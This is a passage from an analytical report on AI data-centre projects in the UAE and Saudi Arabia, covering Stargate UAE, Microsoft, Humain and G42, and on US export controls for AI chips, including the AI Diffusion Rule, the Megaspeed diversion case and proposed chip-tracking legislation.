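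Epoch AI expects the cluster to have five times the power of its first 200 megawatts by early 2028, but eight times the computing capacity. The projection therefore depends on more efficient chips filling most of the remaining space. IEEE ComSoc noted that in May 2025 the partners had not finalised anything beyond the first 200 megawatts.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE make up 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity, and the rest of Stargate UAE makes up another 16 per cent. The remaining 80 per cent is still only a plan. Officials have been reconsidering it since the Iranian attacks and may spread that capacity across the country.

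OpenAI's commitment is the weakest part of the project. American and Emirati officials had boasted that it would be the first tenant and would eventually take 20 per cent of the campus, or 1 gigawatt. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), citing people familiar with the deal, reported that by mid-September 2026 OpenAI had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled. Fakti.bg, summarising the same report, attributes the delay to the danger of attack. OpenAI did not comment to the Journal, but a few days earlier it had told Reuters that it was making "good progress on the infrastructure".

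On 3 November, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had since signed a series of other agreements in Abu Dhabi, covering energy, investment and public services. Lee does not list a lease on the campus among them. Funds in the region were also reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI. If they invest, Abu Dhabi could become both a part-owner of OpenAI and its landlord.

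G42 could build for more than a year without a signed tenant because it has state backing. Banks normally won't lend a private developer the cost of construction until the tenant has signed. In Ohio, even OpenAI's signature was not enough, and NVIDIA had to guarantee part of the lease. A state-backed developer can start earlier, but it bears the risk that the tenant never signs.

### Microsoft in the UAE: a cloud company spending its own money

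Microsoft installs its own equipment in the UAE, holds the export licences for the chips and sells the computing to its own customers, who can use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others as well as Microsoft's own. Microsoft (2025) put its total spending in the country at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029. The company also published a breakdown of that total, which few others do.

| Billions of dollars | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 | Total |
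|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in G42 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |
| Data centres, including chips | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| Local running costs and cost of goods sold | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| **Total** | **7.3** | **7.9** | **15.2** |

Two-thirds of Microsoft's "investment" pays for data centres and their equipment. Nearly a quarter is the ordinary cost of doing business in the country, which a factory owner would not usually count as investment. The commitment is still large for Microsoft, whose packages for countries such as Indonesia, France and the UK have usually been worth $2 billion to $3 billion, according to Semafor.

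In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced a 200-megawatt expansion in the UAE, which Khazna will deliver and which should start running before the end of 2026, according to LexisNexis' *Microsoft, G42 announce 200 MW data centre capacity expansion in the UAE*. The companies gave no further detail. At Epoch AI's American prices, the servers and networks for 200 megawatts would cost about $4.8 billion, and the buildings and electrical equipment another $2.8 billion. Microsoft plans to spend $5.5 billion on data centres in the UAE from 2026 to 2029. That would cover the servers and networks but not the buildings as well, which is consistent with Khazna owning the buildings and leasing them to Microsoft.

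Microsoft is also a minority shareholder in G42 and has a board seat, currently held by its president, Brad Smith. When Microsoft bought the stake in 2024, the two companies signed the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a binding contract that they drafted in consultation with both governments. It commits them to meet or exceed American standards in areas such as cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and checks on customers' identities.

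In September 2026 Microsoft said it would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, according to CNA's *Microsoft plans $10 billion-plus Gulf investment with focus on resilience*. Only $2 billion of this is new, EnterpriseAM reports. The remainder, roughly $8 billion, is close to the $7.9 billion Microsoft had already planned to spend in the UAE alone, although Microsoft president Brad Smith declined to break the total down by country. Adding the September figure to the $15.2 billion Microsoft had previously announced for the UAE would therefore probably count much of the money twice.

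### Humain: a national company that sells capacity

Saudi Arabia's main project centres on Humain, a company that the state created for the purpose and owns through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Humain buys chips, runs a cloud service and develops data centres for other companies. It aims to have 3 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034.

Humain's role varies by contract. At Oxagon, the industrial district of the planned city of Neom on the Red Sea coast, it is developing a campus with the digital-infrastructure company DataVolt, which will own and operate the site. The first phase is designed for 360 megawatts, of which 100 are under construction. In October 2026 Nebius, which rents out AI computing, agreed to a preliminary framework for up to 50 megawatts there from the end of 2027. EnterpriseAM describes Nebius as Humain's first named international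 anchor customer, meaning a large early tenant whose commitment helps the developer find other tenants and lenders. Nebius would have its own customers, so the chips' users may be two contracts away from the building's owner.

Humain's latest order from NVIDIA covers up to 84 megawatts of computing, or about 27,000 chips. The first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 Blackwell chips, are for Humain's own cloud and should start arriving in late 2026. Another 70 megawatts of next-generation Vera Rubin chips should follow from mid-2027, and Humain has set aside 50 of those megawatts for an unnamed American client.

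These numbers are small beside Humain's targets. The company now aims for 1.7 gigawatts in 2027, and the NVIDIA order would fill about 5 per cent of that. Humain may have other orders, and a building can be ready before its chips are, but the gap shows how much of the plan still depends on customers. Humain intends to sign customers first and then use their contracts to raise money, because its chief executive, Tareq Amin, wants to rely less on the company's shareholder. It is also seeking regulators' approval for a domestic data-centre fund that would start with $2.5 billion. Without borrowing, that would pay for about 65 megawatts of fully equipped capacity, based on Epoch AI's figures for American prices. The Nebius framework matters more for the loans it might help Humain raise than for its 50 megawatts, but it will not help much while Nebius can still leave.

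American cloud companies are also building in Saudi Arabia. EnterpriseAM reported in late October that Microsoft would open a cloud region there to customers in November, and that Amazon planned to offer up to 50 megawatts in the country's first AI zone by 2028.

### Agreements between governments

The Abu Dhabi campus is based on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, a framework that the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 builds the data centres, and American companies operate them and sell cloud services from them. The computing is reserved for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, so Emirati ministries and firms would buy it through one of those companies. The UAE also promised to prevent diversion of the chips, and both governments promised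 to tighten checks on who uses them. According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites in return for American technology.

The framework has survived the war. The embassy presents the favoured export status that the UAE received in July 2026 as one result of the framework. G42 is also testing a monitoring system, the "Common Operating Picture", which the embassy says will show American officials in real time which users and jobs are on G42's American chips. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, has described the system as voluntary.

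OpenAI for Countries is a company's sales programme, though it can resemble a diplomatic agreement. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the programme as help for governments that want their own AI capacity, "in coordination with the U.S. government". OpenAI set an initial goal of 10 partnerships, and the UAE was the first. The Emirati deal combines a computing cluster in the UAE with Emirati investment in Stargate in the United States, and includes a promise of ChatGPT access throughout the UAE.

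India is another candidate. *OpenAI partners with Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and more*, on the education company DeepLearning.AI's site, lists a 1-gigawatt Stargate project there, alongside the one in the UAE. As in Abu Dhabi, a project can be listed well before a tenant signs.

The American AI Exports Program offers government backing to companies selling American AI abroad. President Trump ordered its creation in July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries or regions that combine chips and data-centre capacity with models, security and applications. The Commerce Department chooses which packages to support, and agencies can then offer those projects federal help such as loans, guarantees and insurance against political risk. The projects remain subject to export controls, so the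 American government can be their lender or guarantor as well as their regulator.

Pax Silica is a wider US State Department initiative for cooperation on the AI supply chain, including chips and critical minerals. The UAE signed its declaration on 14 January 2026, though signing does not give a data centre any chips or tenants. The embassy lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, Australia, Singapore, Israel and the Netherlands as other members. Most of them are long-standing American partners in the chip industry, whereas the UAE mainly contributes money and energy. AGSI, a think tank that studies the Gulf, argues that Washington is consolidating a technological alliance with the rich Gulf states by including them.

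Some companies invest without waiting for an agreement of this kind. In Egypt, two local companies, Hassan Allam Digital Infrastructure and A15, committed an initial $400 million to data centres in the summer of 2026, according to EnterpriseAM. It sees them as trying to win business that the war might drive from the Gulf. At Epoch AI's figures for American prices, that would build and equip about 10 megawatts. Khazna has also looked at sites abroad, including a possible 100-megawatt one in Turkey, which would make G42 itself a foreign landlord.

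### Who could stop the gigawatt

The table follows Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt through each of these roles.

| Role | Who holds it | How they could stop or delay the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | G42, through Khazna | Halt construction or refuse access |
| Chips | Probably G42, perhaps with Oracle; NVIDIA supplies them | Not order them, or not deliver them |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Withdraw staff and software |
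| Tenancy | OpenAI, with no lease reported | Rent elsewhere |
| Lending | No lender named in public; G42 pays for the buildings | Refuse further money |
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Cut power, permits or access to the site |
| Supplier state | United States | Block new chips or withdraw approval of an operator |

Many of these parties would act together. The person who controls G42 is also the country's national security adviser, so the landlord and the host state would probably refuse together. OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA and Cisco must all obey US law, so the US government has legal power over the suppliers, the operators and the tenant even without any power over the building.

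In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that the US government would authorise advanced data centres in the UAE and elsewhere abroad only if they used operators and cloud companies it had approved. He gave six examples, including Oracle and OpenAI, according to The National (2025). This condition let Washington stop a project before its chips arrived. The July 2026 UAE rule weakened that control by letting G42 and Core42 import chips without a licence, though BIS can change its rules.

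American control weakens once the chips are installed. Officials can block further shipments, and operators can stop maintaining the software, but the chips stay in Abu Dhabi. G42's monitoring system would let Washington see how G42 was using them but not turn them off. Washington would regain some control as the chips aged, since a site must replace them every few years to stay near the frontier. Abu Dhabi controls the electricity throughout, but cutting the power would leave G42 with billions of dollars of idle equipment and put the next shipment at risk.

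OpenAI, the intended tenant, is the only party known to have held back so far. If it never signs, G42 will still have the buildings and probably the chips. G42 could look for another American company, as Emirati leaders were already doing for the rest of the campus in 2025, or Core42 could sell the computing power itself. If Core42 did so, the cluster would lack the American operator that the original deal depended on.

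## Export licences decided by the destination country

The US government can stop a data centre abroad mainly by refusing an export licence for its chips. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination country and the companies that will own or use the chips. For most buyers, the country determines whether a licence is needed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed its list of controlled countries several times since 2022.

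### How the EAR controls a chip

The EAR include the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology that may need a licence. Accelerators fall under entry 3A090. Paragraph (a), the strictest category, includes the H100 and the Blackwell chips. Paragraph (b) covers weaker data-centre chips, and paragraph (c) covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain the chips. A machine already listed under another entry, for example because of its encryption, gets the suffix ".z" if it contains a controlled accelerator. Exporters therefore cannot avoid the controls by shipping finished servers instead of loose chips.

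BIS also sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, which are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). BIS counts Hong Kong as part of China and applies the same chip rules to Macau. Group D:1 contains countries that raise other national-security concerns, such as Vietnam, and D:4 contains those that raise concerns about missile technology, such as Saudi Arabia. Exporters need a licence to ship accelerators to a country in any of these three groups, unless it also belongs to A:5 or A:6, the groups for allies and close partners.

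An exporter that needs a licence may still get one. BIS sets a review policy for each kind of shipment to guide officials' decisions. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant can make an exceptional case. In a case-by-case review, they start without a presumption either way. Some shipments qualify for a licence exception, which lets the exporter ship without applying if it meets fixed conditions.

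The EAR apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A dealer in Singapore may therefore need American permission to sell a server to a customer in Jakarta or to another company in Singapore. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to accelerators made in Taiwan that never enter the United States.

A foreign-made product is normally exempt from the re-export rules if the share of its value that comes from controlled American parts is below a low threshold, called the de minimis level. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule removes this exemption for anyone who knows that the product will go to a data centre renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

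The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few officers abroad, and they need the host state's consent to inspect a site. These inspections, called end-use checks, establish whether goods are where the exporter said they would be. If BIS loses confidence in a company, it can add the company to the Entity List. Companies on the list need a licence for American goods that other buyers can import without one.

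### From China to third countries

BIS introduced the chip controls in October 2022, mainly for China and Macau. In the same rule, it warned that it might tighten restrictions on companies in any country whose government prevented end-use checks, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

Within a year, BIS had seen Chinese companies using third countries to obtain or access chips. It responded in October 2023 with two rules, which took effect that November. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes how the rules lowered the performance at which a chip needs a licence and extended the requirement to more destinations, including Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman and Bahrain.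 Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand were not in any of the controlled groups, so suppliers could still send accelerators there without a licence, provided the chips were not for a Chinese company.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to close such gaps all at once. The earlier rules left many destinations uncontrolled, as Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) notes, so the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for every country and then eased the requirement for trusted ones. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) sets out the three tiers:

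| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | 18, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom | Unlimited chips without a licence application |
| Arms-embargoed | 23, including China, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |
| Everyone else | The rest of the world | National cap of 790 million TPP, which could double if the government made security commitments |

The cap equalled about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 Blackwell B200s. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, with about 100,000 Blackwell chips, would have needed about five times the Emirati allowance. The middle tier also included close American partners such as Poland and Portugal, which belong to the European Union and NATO but were not on the list of 18 countries.

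Two arrangements softened the cap. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Large cloud companies could also apply for a "universal" authorisation to build data centres worldwide. In return they had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country elsewhere. The scheme would have favoured cloud companies from the United States and its allies over local ones in the middle tier.

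Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and US partners, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, and exporters could not be sure which parts still applied. The November 2026 rule removed the tiers, the caps and a related control on model weights (the parameters of a trained model). BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule, along with an exception that lets manufacturers send chips abroad for assembly, testing and storage.

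### Chips for China, case by case

While BIS was dropping the worldwide scheme, it also loosened the rule for China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let NVIDIA sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into a rule the next month (Federal Register, 2026), moving some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls well within both limits, but a Blackwell B200 far exceeds the first. The exporter must then show that:

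- the sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments to US customers;
- the Chinese recipient screens its own customers and can keep unauthorised users off the chips;
- an independent American laboratory has tested a sample of the chips in the United States.

The applicant must also list any remote users with headquarters in China and certain other countries, including Russia and Iran.

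The easier review applies only to exports from the United States. To qualify, a chip made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States on its way to China, because BIS still presumes denial for direct shipments. BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. Tencent could therefore apply for H200s in Shenzhen with some hope of success, but BIS would almost certainly refuse an application for its data centre in another country.

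By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers under its revised review policy, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If all were H200s, they would have about as much processing power as Amazon's New Carlisle site. But none had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later stopped selling H200s to China, so the policy change has so far given Chinese buyers little computing power.

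### Five more countries

Since 19 November 2026, BIS has required an export licence for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual arrangement for a Commerce Department regulation.

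Officials review applications case by case. They consider the effect on US national security and foreign policy, how well the destination country's own export controls work, and how closely it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Only the first factor depends much on the buyer, so a careful company in a country with weak controls can do little about the other two.

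An exporter needs no licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent, in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report by the first business day of the following month, listing the product, its TPP, the quantity, the date, the destination, and every party to the sale with its ultimate parent. Oracle could therefore keep adding chips at its site in Batam, Indonesia, while an Indonesian competitor would have to apply for a licence for each expansion.

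BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export-control system. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the list and the exemption may change.

### Sending 10,000 Blackwell chips to four countries

Suppose NVIDIA sells 10,000 Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks to a locally owned cloud company with no Chinese tenants. The order fills 139 racks, which cost about $420 million and draw about 19 megawatts. The chips' combined total processing performance is 400 million.

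| Destination | October 2022 rules | 2023 rules | AI Diffusion Rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | No licence | No licence | No limit | No licence |
| Saudi Arabia | No licence | Licence | Half the national cap | Licence, approval presumed |
| Malaysia | No licence | No licence | Half the national cap | Licence, case by case |
| China | Licence, denial presumed | Licence, denial presumed | Denial presumed | Licence, denial presumed |

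An exporter can ship chips to Germany without a licence, though it must still check who owns the buyer and who will use them. Exports to Saudi Arabia need a licence, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) lists a presumption of approval for countries in groups D:1 and D:4. The same presumption applies to the United Arab Emirates when a licence is needed, but the country's special status lets named recipients import without one.

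Malaysia's position has changed most. Until 18 November the Malaysian buyer was treated like the German one, but it now faces a stricter review than the Saudi buyer. An American buyer would need a licence in Saudi Arabia but not in Malaysia, because the exemption applies only to the five new countries. The Chinese buyer is refused whichever rules apply, since each chip's TPP of 40,000 is nearly twice the limit for case-by-case review. It could apply for 10,000 H200s instead, but NVIDIA no longer sells them.

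### Evidence of diversion

The case for controlling chip exports to third countries depends on how many of the chips are passed on to China. This is hard to measure because the people involved hide it, and the firmest official figures are counts of prosecutions. The Justice and Commerce departments said in November 2026 that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

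At $3 million a rack, a billion dollars would buy about 24,000 Blackwell chips, so the cases could involve enough hardware for several large clusters. The estimate is rough because some of the goods may have been older chips or may have sold at inflated prices. The charges are allegations until a court rules on them, and they leave out any smuggling that investigators missed.

Some people take the models that Chinese companies release as evidence that chips were diverted. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had used Blackwell chips for their latest models. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips in another country, so nobody can work out from the models alone how many chips were smuggled.

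The best-known case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and once a major NVIDIA customer, which US authorities suspect of diverting chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked NVIDIA for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected the company with Singaporean officials that June, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

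The accusation became a crisis for NVIDIA on 29 October 2026, when The New York Times published an assessment by American intelligence officials, as Lau and colleagues recount. The officials believed that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset and was close to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. On 8 November Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair. NVIDIA's board opened an independent investigation and said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, according to Beebom's *NVIDIA President Jensen Huang Resigns, Board Names Interim CEO* (2026). Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors.

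The US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies from Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS will probably refuse most licences for them, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). A listing is an administrative decision and does not require a conviction.

No court has found that Megaspeed diverted chips. The company says that it obeys US export controls and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. The two departments have promised to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". CNN reported that US officials disagreed about the evidence for the spying claim, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said that investigators had not reached a conclusion. China calls the claim groundless.

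Critics in both parties blame the Commerce Department for waiting so long to list Megaspeed. The New York Times reported that Commerce's agents had pursued the company for months until NVIDIA's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are investigating Commerce's handling of the case.

The Megaspeed case exposes a weakness in the old country test, whatever the investigators conclude. Singapore was not a controlled destination, so NVIDIA needed no licence to supply a Singaporean company unless it knew of a Chinese owner or end user. Officials began asking questions only after the chips had been delivered. Under the November rule, a similar company would have to apply for a licence before delivery.

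### Finding out where the chips are

Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors (the usual name for NVIDIA's accelerators) and their power use. The two figures are more useful together, because a site that has imported 10,000 Blackwell chips but draws only two or three megawatts either has most of them switched off or does not have them. The disclosures could also help Malaysian buyers get licences, because BIS considers a country's own controls when it reviews an application.

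The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks on the chips themselves. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported accelerators. The mechanism could be software, firmware (the low-level code built into a device), hardware or a physical measure, and on-site audits would be enough to meet the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, arguing that only surprise visits would stop owners from preparing. She also argues that a year is too long to wait. Rehman has no legal training, but inspectors in other fields make unannounced visits for the same reason.

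One form of location check measures delay. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, and the chip returns a signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent must have come from within 1,000 kilometres. A fast enough reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur, for example, can show that a chip is not in Beijing. The check does not identify who is using the chip, so a data centre that rents all its capacity to a Chinese company would pass.

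An industry group that includes NVIDIA had argued that tracking processors was untested and perhaps infeasible. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report the location of processors for US government audits. The announcement weakens the argument that the Chip Security Act's requirements cannot be met, although NVIDIA has not yet shown how well the software resists tampering.

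### The defence bill

Congress may soon write some of these controls into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include three chip bills in the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that his was the last approval the bills needed for inclusion. As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three have a good chance of becoming law.

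- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, and limit remote access to them. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe an earlier draft in which it was permanent.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The Match Act would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to China, including by the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron. US officials would first negotiate with allied governments.

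BIS already presumes it will deny licences for Blackwell sales to China, so the AI Overwatch Act would change little at first. It would mainly stop a president from relaxing the policy by regulation, as the administration did for the H200 in January. As introduced, the bill also gave Congress 30 days to block certain licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), but it is unclear whether the review period has survived the negotiations.

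### The cost to honest buyers

Under country lists, an honest company and a smuggler in the same country face the same rules, at least until officials have read their applications. The honest company may lose customers while it waits for a licence, and it has to compete with nearby American companies that don't need one. A government that sees its firms held back may look for a supplier that makes fewer checks, and China wants to be that supplier.

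The chip industry's main lobby group, SIA (2024), also told BIS that more than 80 per cent of US semiconductor sales are overseas and that this revenue pays for the research that keeps American companies ahead. The figure covers every kind of chip, including many that BIS does not control. The argument is weaker while accelerators are scarce, because NVIDIA can sell American cloud companies the chips it cannot sell in Malaysia.

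So far there is little sign that the controls are pushing buyers outside China towards Chinese chips. Chinese companies have begun to switch, and DeepSeek plans to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. But other large Chinese technology companies still depend on CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its chips, even though they have the strongest reasons to switch. A Malaysian cloud company that can still apply for NVIDIA's Blackwell chips has less reason to accept weaker chips and rewrite its software.

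Supporters of the lists also point out that buyers went through third countries when BIS controlled only China, and that much of the business moved to South-East Asia when it added the Gulf and Vietnam. Judging each buyer individually would spare honest companies, but sellers and officials would have to spot a false customer before delivery. NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed only after Commerce had been investigating for months.

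The objection is therefore strongest on fairness and delay, and weaker on Chinese competition. Waiting a few weeks for a BIS licence is a nuisance, but a developer that has to wait most of a year may lose its tenant and its loan.

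## Export licences decided by who receives the chips

Officials can spare honest buyers some of this delay by using a recipient test instead of a country test. The need for a licence then depends on who will take delivery of the chips or use them, not on where the chips are going. Export rules distinguish between the purchaser, who pays, the ultimate consignee, who takes final delivery, and the end user, who uses the goods. At a foreign data centre, these may be three companies from three countries.

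Deciding licences by recipient can tighten the rules or loosen them. BIS requires licences for exports to Chinese-owned companies in countries where their competitors need none, and it exempts a short list of named recipients in the United Arab Emirates, where everyone else still needs one.

### Chinese companies outside China

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send accelerators to any company that is headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is, regardless of where the company takes delivery. A Japanese cloud company can import Blackwell chips into Osaka without a licence, but the Japanese subsidiary of a Chinese cloud company needs one. Without this rule, a Chinese company could get round the country lists by ordering chips through a subsidiary registered in an uncontrolled country.

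BIS's decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule gave exporters some reason to wonder whether the headquarters rule still applied. BIS settled the question with guidance on 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. The headquarters rule still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

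An exporter has to find out who owns the buyer. If a Singaporean company belongs to a Cayman Islands holding company, which belongs to a group in Shenzhen, the sale needs a licence. An exporter that checks only the Singaporean company will miss that requirement, so Crowell & Moring advises exporters to trace ownership up to the ultimate parent company.

In November 2026, BIS interpreted the headquarters rule broadly. The rule covers chips sold "for" a Chinese company. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says this includes sales in which the Chinese company is the direct or indirect purchaser, or will remotely use more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. BIS maintains that the rule always had this meaning, and it told companies that had broken it to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects contestable. Those claims matter to any operator that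 built a site mainly for a Chinese tenant and believed it needed no licence because its own headquarters were elsewhere.

### The validated end-user programme

In October 2024 BIS extended its Validated End User programme to data centres. The programme already covered certain buyers in China and India, and data centres could now qualify in any country where accelerators needed a licence, except those under an arms embargo. An approved data centre could receive chips and other controlled equipment without a separate licence for each sale.

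In return, the operator had to disclose a great deal about its business. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), an application had to include:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it;
- any dealings with companies on US sanctions lists or the Entity List;
- the site's physical security, and the rules on which employees could enter or log in;
- a plan showing how much computing power each use required;
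- the network's design and service providers, with a plan to keep prohibited suppliers out.

The operator's own government also had to give Washington assurances about the safe use of the chips, and officials assessed that country's export controls. A company with excellent security could therefore be refused because of its government.

BIS reviewed applications with the departments of State, Defense and Energy. An approved operator received a letter setting conditions to suit the risk, such as a ban on access for anyone working for a company on the Entity List, or a limit on the computing power it could sell to countries of concern. It had to tell BIS twice a year which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were. American officials could inspect the site. The operator could not pass the chips to another company, even in the same country, and BIS could suspend or withdraw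 its status at any time.

BIS expected only ten applications to the programme. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule created a "universal" status for large cloud companies and a "national" status that let a company from any country not under an arms embargo build data centres in specified places.

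The November 2026 rule abolished the programme. Holland & Knight and Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) both describe this as part of the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, although the programme predated that rule by three months. Neither mentions a replacement. A Saudi operator now has to apply for licences however good its security is. The closest equivalent to the old programme is BIS's July 2026 list of approved recipients in the UAE, whose published requirements are much less demanding.

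### The first Gulf licences

Exports of accelerators to Saudi Arabia and the UAE needed licences throughout 2025, and American companies operating in the UAE got them first. Microsoft says the licences it received in September 2025 let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE, as much newer Blackwell GB300s. Measured by total processing performance, that equals about 19,000 H100s, the generation after the A100.

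In October the US government allowed NVIDIA to sell chips to American companies with data centres in the UAE, but not to G42. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, citing Bloomberg, values the licence at tens of billions of dollars and mentions 500,000 chips in its headline. At $3 million a rack, 500,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $21 billion. Both figures therefore seem to be for the UAE's full yearly allowance under the May 2025 framework, and the first licences probably covered much less.

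G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025, the same day as Humain. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, "Both companies are receiving approvals to purchase the equivalent of up to 35,000" Blackwell GB300s, which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. Business Recorder's *US authorizes export of advanced American semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025) gives a single figure for the two companies, which reads like a shared total.

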